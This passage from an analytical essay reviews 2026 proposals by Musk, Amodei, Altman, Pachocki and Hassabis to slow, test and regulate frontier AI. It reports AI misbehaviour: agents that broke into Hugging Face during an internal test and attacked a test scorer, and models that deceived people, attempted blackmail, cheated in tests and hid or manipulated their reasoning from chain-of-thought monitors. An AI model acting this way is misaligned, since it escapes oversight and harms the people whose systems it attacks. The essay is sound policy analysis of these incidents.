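The company has also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and weaknesses (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). That is awkward for Musk, who wants the leading companies to talk to one another about safety.

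### Asking rivals to check each other

In the interview with The Economist, Musk proposed that the heads of the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and that each company give its competitors a week or two to examine a new model before release. If they found a serious problem and the developer did not deal with it, "that would be the moment for government to step in", he said, according to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could decide whether a model was fit for release. In 2023, by contrast, he had called for strong regulation.

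Musk repeated the proposal on 14 September 2026 at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and extended it to "three or four" leading Chinese companies. He compared the current system to pupils marking their own homework. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he acknowledged that none of xAI's rivals had agreed. He thought China probably would agree, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*, but he did not indicate that any Chinese company had said it would.

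Peer review would draw on competitors' expertise and their commercial motive to find faults, and it could start without waiting for a new regulator. But the same motive could lead competitors to exaggerate a fault to delay a rival, or to study the model for ideas. They might also be lenient with each other, since each would expect the others to examine its own models later. An independent body would avoid some of these conflicts, and Musk has been open to one. In July he called Hassabis's plan for an industry body to test frontier models "a thoughtful framework overall", as Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reports.

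At the same conference, Musk mocked companies that put the chance of destroying humanity at 10% and then ask investors how many shares they would like. 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a Chinese report on the speech, notes that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing, while Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, partly for safety reasons. The criticism applies at least as well to Musk, who puts the risk at 10% to 20% and whose company SpaceX went public after absorbing xAI. He told The Economist that one reason for the listing was to let ordinary people own part of SpaceX.

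### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, two days before that speech, Musk reposted Amodei's call for pacing with the words "Dario is right". Many reporters treated this as full agreement. Day (2026), for example, opens *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* by counting Musk among three chief executives who had called for the industry to slow down.

Less than two months earlier, Musk had said that trying to slow AI was pointless. The Hugging Face break-in may have changed his mind, since he recorded the interview with The Economist the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Or he may have meant only that Amodei was right about the danger. 凤凰网 supports the second reading. It reports, without quoting Musk, that he later clarified that he agreed about the risk but did not accept Amodei's whole plan.

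According to Outlook India, Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public.

This is a different policy from pacing, because developers would keep improving their models at full speed and only be more selective about what they sold. Withholding a capability can prevent much misuse by denying criminals access to it, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and recursive self-improvement would also take place inside the companies. A company that kept its best model to itself could still use it to build a stronger one, and outsiders would know less about its progress.

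Altman answered Amodei by promising that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. Musk made no such promise for xAI, as ABC Color's *Elon Musk coincide con sus rivales Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026) noted at the time. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) argues that Musk's endorsement required nothing of him, and that neither he nor Altman defended pacing after President Trump attacked it. Musk's speech on 14 September defended testing rather than pacing, so it does not rebut Grech's charge.

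Musk has business reasons both to favour a slowdown and to oppose one. In July he admitted that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic, which he had once dismissed and now considered the front-runner, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. If the leading companies slowed down, Grok would have a better chance of catching up. But Anthropic also pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre in Memphis, the Miami Herald reports, and it might rent less if it trained less. His business interests are therefore weak evidence of whether he meant what he wrote.

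### The five questions

| Question | Musk in 2023 | Musk in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Loss of control, with a low chance of extinction | The same, with a 10% to 20% chance of extinction |
| What cause? | Careless development of AI that is smarter than people | AI that goes rogue, in a race he thinks nobody can stop |
| What action? | A pause of at least six months, and regulation | Testing by rivals; withholding some new capabilities |
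| Who must act? | Companies, then governments | Companies, with government as a last resort |
| When does it end? | When safety protocols are in place (the letter) | No end point; rivals would check each new model |

### After the November elections

On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democrats' agenda. Musk replied, "It's a Brave New World". *It's a Brave New World* (Roy, 2026) notes that he did not explain himself. His reply, which uses the title of Aldous Huxley's novel, could be a comment on AI, Ansari's proposal or the election results. Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026) reports that Musk had spent around $250 million supporting Republican candidates for Congress. He had many reasons to back them, but most of the pressure for a binding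 slowdown came from Democrats.

Two days later he described the benefits of superintelligence to the investor Ron Baron. He said it would more than satisfy every human need and give everyone a high income and better medical care than the best now available. Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô* also reports his forecast that AI could increase the world's economic output by 20% to 30%.

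## Dario Amodei: the case for building and the case for pacing

Amodei's reason for building AI resembles Musk's, since both men expect others to build it whatever they do. But Amodei also explains how one careful company could make its rivals safer. Since September 2026, he has asked for rules that would slow both his own company and its rivals. He set out his case in four essays that year.

### Why he builds AI

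In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In his view, delaying AI therefore means more people die, apart from anything competitors might do.

Amodei argues for building powerful AI partly because he believes other people will build it anyway. If careful developers refuse, he thinks the world will either lose the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

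The second is that the size of the risk depends on what developers do. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back if something looks wrong.

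The third step is what he calls the "race to the top". A company that leads the field and behaves responsibly can pressure the others to copy it. It can publish safety techniques for them to adopt, attract the researchers they want to hire, and tell the public enough about the risks to ask every company harder questions.

Amodei's main example comes from hiring. When a recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that applicants may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. Competition for staff is also likely to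 work best for practices that are easy to adopt, because a company that copies a long delay may gain applicants but also falls behind its rivals.

### The cost of being in front

Amodei concedes that his strategy has a built-in conflict. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", because they have to work faster to catch up. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this conflict but has often given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. In October, he gave examples in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's record, including delaying the release of its Mythos model, strictly filtering biological questions, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot in these cases but thinks that in several of them it had little choice.

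In a footnote to Part 2, Amodei adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for staying in the lead, since Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence. It is also hard to reconcile with a comment on Calvin's list that Anthropic made after the White House accord on AI safety in September: "you can't do safety from second place".

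Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, that any company could use Amodei's reasoning to justify continuing to race. In January, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that Amodei had in effect committed himself to the race by insisting that others would go ahead regardless. In his response to Part 2, he says Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and the other towards its own safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate.

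This objection is serious because any developer can use the first step of Amodei's argument. OpenAI, xAI and a Chinese company can each point out that the others won't stop, and each will be right, partly because the others reason the same way. Amodei can escape the problem only through rules that bind his competitors too. He asked for light rules of that kind in January and much stronger ones by November.

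### January: limited rules

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country in about 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. He thought AI might match them within one or two years, though it could take considerably longer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

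He saw five dangers in this "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It might have hostile aims of its own, or help terrorists kill on a large scale. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the rapid change could be destabilising in ways that nobody foresees.

On the first danger, Amodei disagreed with people who think AI cannot turn against its developers because they train it to follow instructions. He answered that models had already deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated in tests. The opposite view, that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, is a stronger version of Hinton's argument. Amodei found it too theoretical. He wrote that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He was more worried that some of their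 strange behaviour would turn out to be persistent and destructive, for reasons nobody could predict. The Hugging Face break-in six months later, with its pointless attack on a test scorer, fits this description fairly well.

Amodei proposed modest remedies. He wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", because rules often backfire and people who doubt the risks might be right. He criticised "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and blamed some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. Mowshowitz thought this caricatured people more worried than Amodei. But Amodei also wrote that much stronger action might become necessary with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

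### June: rules like those for aircraft

By June, Amodei believed that such evidence had started to arrive. *Policy on the AI Exponential* mainly cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that convinced him that AI was now a serious threat to computer security. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so stricter laws might have targeted the wrong things.

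He now wanted the government to treat the most powerful models the way the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified outsider, either a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

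In the same essay, however, Amodei asked drug regulators to speed up, because approval takes seven to eight years and AI could soon flood them with promising new treatments.

The June plan had an important gap because it let the government block only the release of a finished model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following month were running in an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late. Amodei thought tougher measures might be needed "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He warned against acting before the evidence justified it, but three months later he called for a slowdown.

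### Why he changed his mind in September

Amodei gave two reasons in September: the growing role of AI in building AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face. He had raised the first in January, when he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work and might build its own successors within a year or two. In September, he said the pace had become "drastically faster" since about the summer.

Amodei treated the break-in as a warning to the whole industry, because similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he partly blamed Anthropic's incidents on its failure to filter all the faulty exercises out of training. He also admitted that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

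Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months covers March to September 2027. He called it a worry, and it assumes that models will become much more capable without becoming better aligned. The assumption about capability is easier to defend than the one about alignment, which companies have worked on since the break-in. Much would also depend on how well people could defend their networks, and Amodei wrote in November that AI would probably be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI. The forecast shows how urgent he thinks the problem is, but it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

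### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, so he believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

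According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would have companies use that time to run their operations with fewer mistakes, bring models closer to human values, learn more about how the models work inside, and test them for longer.

This is a good answer if the only purpose of a pause is laboratory research. But the pause letter also called for auditors, regulators and shared safety protocols, which don't require advanced models to study. Amodei complained in June that governments were at least a year behind the technology. A six-month pause in 2023 would not have closed that gap, but it might have given them a start. He could reply, as he argued in June, that rules written that early would have been badly designed. Even so, governments could have hired experts and set up testing bodies before they knew exactly what to test.

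### Embedded evaluators and their independence

The September plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, embedded evaluators. Amodei gave METR as an example. Anthropic would give the evaluators desks, access badges and laptops, and let them talk directly to staff. They would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products, and could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Infobae reports that Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

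This could be important to any agreement to slow down, because each company would want proof that its rivals were complying. It also fills the gap in the June plan, since evaluators inside a company can see a dangerous experiment before a model is ready for release. But Infobae objects that letting others watch is different from slowing down, and that any real slowdown in the plan always depended on someone else.

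An evaluator that a company invites in may also not be fully independent. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic chose to work with METR and decides which information is too sensitive to publish. It has already used that power to remove from METR's November assessment most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have so far not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

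METR was still able to publish its main conclusion and disclose that evidence was missing. This makes the arrangement more than public relations, but readers have to trust METR where they cannot check its reasoning. In November Amodei proposed requiring all frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. This would stop a company from sending evaluators away when they became inconvenient, but they would be properly independent only if someone other than the company chose them and settled disputes about what to publish.

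### Cooperation between companies and with China

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. American competition law makes this difficult, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian report based on Associated Press reporting, says that the US government might have to grant the companies exemptions. Amodei wanted the companies to start on voluntary standards, since laws take time to pass.

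The third step is for democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) notes that he first suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as part of this step. Amodei compared the limit to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and thought it only just possible. It would be hard to achieve, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile launcher.

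He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from stealing or copying American models. These measures could protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they give China a reason to distrust the offer. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September newsletter article by Alberto, reports that the Chinese side dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" and that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel might help in an emergency, but it does not limit what either country builds.

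### Five principles for a law

Amodei published Part 2 on 30 November 2026. He had decided that self-regulation was not enough, since one careless company could endanger everyone. His proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five principles:

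1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Officials could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.
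3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next generation.
5. **Pacing.** Officials could block a model that passed a certain level of capability if its safety and security had not kept up.

The proposal would also let states set stricter rules than the federal law in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

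Some critics think the government would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the regulator, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam also expected established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei had partly answered such criticism in June, when he asked for safeguards against political favouritism and proposed limiting the government's power to four specific risks. But the areas for testing now include "national security", a much vaguer term than "biological weapons", and that vagueness would give officials more room to favour or punish a company. The exemption for small companies would protect a newcomer only until it became good enough to compete at the frontier.

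Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI had the opposite concern. He liked the essay but did not believe Anthropic would lobby for it. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Part 2 takes nearly the opposite position on both points. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone test this promise by writing the bill the essay describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

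### How the speed limit would work

Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with research and full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. He calls the second "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Today's models cannot do it, but he thinks they may be able to soon.

Under his proposal, a company that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. During that time, people would study the new model and could still use it for safety and security work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

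Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would let a company start using only about four new generations of models a year in its research, and a 60-day wait about six. Without a wait, a fully automated company could in principle go through many more. But the rule would not limit how much better each generation was than the last, and the company could keep using older models in its research during the wait.

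Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, therefore has a point when he says the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The speed limit is a sensible guard against a runaway process that no person has time to examine, but by itself it is a weak way to slow development.

It would also be hard to enforce. Officials would have to decide how large an improvement must be before the wait applies. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company could try to pass off a major advance as several small ones. The exemption for safety work could become another loophole. For instance, a model that finds errors in training software may make the next model both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could check how a company was using its new model,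 which is one reason Amodei's principles would work better together.

### Can anyone test for future dangers?

Most of the slowdown would have to come from the fifth principle. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power, which weaken as developers learn to do more with less computation. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests CAISSI, a US body that already works with Anthropic on testing. He proposes no figures, so nobody can yet say whether the rule would delay a model by a week or by years.

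Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, think the whole approach will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Amodei's January essay gives their argument some support, since he wrote that a model might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, so a dangerous fault could escape notice.

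Evaluators who can study the training process have a better chance of finding such a fault than those who test only the finished model, but they would still need to know what to look for. Because they might still miss it, a regulator could block any model that the company could not show to be safe. That would make the fifth principle much stricter, and if nobody could provide convincing evidence, it would amount to the kind of stop Amodei opposes.

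### What Anthropic is doing voluntarily

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles, though Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January. Smaller research projects have continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay.

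Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also started its own waiting period, of 14 days rather than 60 to 90. That would still allow up to 26 new generations a year, so it gives people a brief chance to inspect a new model but hardly limits the pace.

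Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a small start toward the extra year or two he wanted in September, but it weakens Infobae's criticism that Anthropic would slow down only if others did.

### The five questions

| Question | Amodei in January 2026 | Amodei in November 2026 |
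|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Loss of control, mass killing, seizure of power, lost jobs | The same, with more emphasis on loss of control |
| What cause? | Misalignment and misuse, made worse by careless development | The same, together with AI that speeds up its own development |
| What action? | Voluntary safety work and limited rules | Pacing, through tests, evaluators, waiting periods and capability thresholds |
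| Who must act? | Companies first, with some government rules | Governments, while companies begin voluntarily |
| When does it end? | No restraint on development to end | Each wait after 60 to 90 days, unless extended; each block when safety catches up |

### Why he still rejects a stop

Amodei opposes stopping AI development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and he believes people can build AI safely.

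The first reason is mainly an argument against stopping alone. Diario TI reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, the United States could pause briefly and keep its lead, but taking the extra year or two he hopes to gain would erase it unless China slowed down too or chip controls held it back. This explains why he combines pacing with export controls. It also means the first reason would largely disappear if China joined a verified agreement.

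He has offered less support for the third reason. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Part 2 of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely. Hubinger admitted in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would go badly wrong from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A low risk from current models is compatible with his optimism, but it is little evidence of how risky much more powerful ones would be.

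Amodei promises that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". The promise has no trigger, no end condition and nobody to judge whether those conditions are met, all of which his own company expects of a credible pause. It also leaves the decision to people who would have to admit their strategy had failed. His proposed law would be more credible because an outside agency could block a model even if Anthropic still thought it was safe.

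Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, and presumes he would not. A refusal would fit Amodei's other two reasons, since even a worldwide pause would delay the medical advances he hopes for, and he thinks the dangers can be made very small without one.

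## Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman: caution from inside the companies

Two of Amodei's main competitors, Altman and Hassabis, publicly supported his call to pace AI development in September 2026. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators, while Hassabis pointed to a plan of his own. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now works at Microsoft, wrote a book in 2023 about how hard it will be to contain AI. He has been vaguer than Altman and Hassabis about when to slow it down.

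### Altman on regulation, 2015 to 2026

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate it. He suggested, for example, that once software could improve itself, a person should have to approve each round of improvement. Amodei's waiting period is based on much the same idea.

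In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. The same month, he and fellow OpenAI leaders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted an international body to inspect the most powerful projects, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. Altman had therefore suggested a form of pacing more than three years before he endorsed Amodei's. The three wanted to exempt weaker systems from these rules, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported.

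Two years later, in May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Licensing a developer is not quite the same as approving each model, but both let officials block a company in advance, so the two positions are hard to reconcile. Between the hearings, an administration that wanted light regulation had taken office and Chinese developers had moved closer to the frontier, either of which could explain the change.

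Altman has since returned most of the way to his earlier position. In November 2025 OpenAI warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Rediff (2025) reports that the company wanted safety research to inform global decisions, including whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would enforce compliance through access to frontier models and markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes the risk of regulatory capture, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through certification and start-ups do not.

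### What Altman means by pacing

Altman still sounded relaxed in an interview dated 3 September, telling Axios (2026), "It has all gone quite well so far," and describing OpenAI as "pragmatic centrists" who avoided both blind optimism and doomerism. About a week later he told a staff meeting that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with others, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). He then replied to Amodei, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

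The change was less sudden than these dates suggest. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and he had raised it on a podcast in July. But Coxon resigned between the interview and the staff meeting, and the attention the resignation received may have affected what Altman was willing to say in public.

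Altman soon explained that pacing did not mean stopping. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports his view that development should go more slowly than it could, because safety work takes time and resources. OpenAI now prepares a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead) before some of the training runs it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman also wanted independent auditors, shared standards and a federal framework. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he thought the drawbacks were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

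Under this definition, the slowdown is a by-product of safety work, with no target of its own. A company that automated its safety tests could meet the definition while hardly slowing down. The word "some" also lets OpenAI choose which training runs need a safety case.

Altman fears the concentration of power as well as loss of control over AI. He thinks one person, company or country with an extremely powerful AI could impose its worldview on everyone else, so he looks for a "narrow middle path" between going too fast and letting power accumulate. He is therefore wary of any restraint that would leave a single developer in charge. This concern is in some tension with his July proposal, which would let an American-led group decide who gets the best models.

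### Does step-by-step release fit with pacing?

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually more capable systems. Altman argues that nobody can work out from theory alone how a powerful system will fail or what people will do with it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats real-world testing as necessary for safety, alongside laboratory experiments. Small steps let the company find faults while they can do only limited harm, and give schools, employers and governments time to adjust to one model before the next arrives. Altman told a podcaster in August that "society and the model will evolve together" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).

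In 2023 OpenAI also argued against waiting too long. Chips keep improving and becoming more plentiful, so developers who stopped for several years might then make a sudden leap with the computing power that had built up. People would have to adapt to the whole change at once.

A slower pace fits the part of the argument about adaptation because it gives society more time between releases. Step-by-step release does not specify how long that time should be.

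It fits less well with the idea that developers learn about danger by releasing models, because some of the danger now arises before release. The public had no chance to adapt to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still testing them internally. Altman conceded part of this in September, when he said that earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with deploying finished models and that companies now needed tools for the development stage too. Recursive self-improvement would worsen this problem, because a company's internal models could become far more capable than anything the public had used. Learning from mistakes also works only if people can recover from them.

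### Jakub Pachocki's warning

Six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist made a more technical case for slowing down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

Pachocki is mainly worried about how models behave in situations unlike their training. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour, which works well on average but can fail in cases training did not cover. The Hugging Face agents, for example, did not try to manipulate people, but they broke the spirit of other values OpenAI had taught them. Developers can also shape a model through the text it first learns from. If they then train it hard enough to reach difficult goals, he warns, it may learn to bend its apparently good reasoning to suit those goals.

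Since no theory predicts when these methods will fail, OpenAI has to check the results. Its main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a problem. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions.

Pachocki reported that the company could rely on this tool less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. Outsiders can't check the tests behind this claim, but a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its main safety tool.

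Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against dangerous AI. He agreed that people would need them, but did not think this justified racing "at all costs".

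His position has an obvious tension. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that on the same holiday weekend OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. Pachocki, who helps to direct that research, wrote that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think that greatly accelerating such research was the right choice for the field as a whole. Coxon described the same trap two days later. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would, on its own, withhold further scaling "as needed", but he did not say what would make this necessary.

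### Limits on how smart AI may become

In November Pachocki proposed the common limits that Anthropic's Kaplan responded to. Pachocki prefers to measure models by perplexity, a score whose logarithm is the pretraining loss, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At log-perplexities below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that Pachocki calls transformative.

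Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which figure. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. That is a good reason to agree on a limit before reaching that range. Pachocki suggested that developers might have to find a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring before crossing the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

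OpenAI's figures support Kaplan's objection to a limit based on loss alone. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Pachocki does want to combine loss with other measurements, but those would have to capture much of the improvement in capability.

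Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where he and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it went far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

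Under Amodei's plan, officials would stop blocking a model once its safety had caught up, whereas Altman's limits could hold back an AI that had passed every safety test. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) obscures this difference by presenting Altman's concern as one about speed. The statements it quotes are about how far AI should surpass people, and Altman could accept rapid progress up to that level.

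Altman thinks society should set the limits on AI, but he has not explained how it would do so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how limits would be enforced and what role governments would play. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that people around the world should decide the bounds for AI democratically, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

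### Hassabis would slow down if everyone did

Hassabis has wanted slower, more scientific development for years. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more work like AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system for which he shared a Nobel Prize. He has also suggested that scientists from around the world should collaborate on the last steps towards artificial general intelligence, as physicists collaborate at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

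At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. He does not object to a pause in principle, but a single country's refusal would mean his condition was not met. Under his answer, Google would not have to do anything until others had brought about a worldwide agreement.

In a talk published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he also spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and called for regulation that could keep up with them. The next month he proposed an institution that could provide such regulation.

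### A standards body for frontier AI

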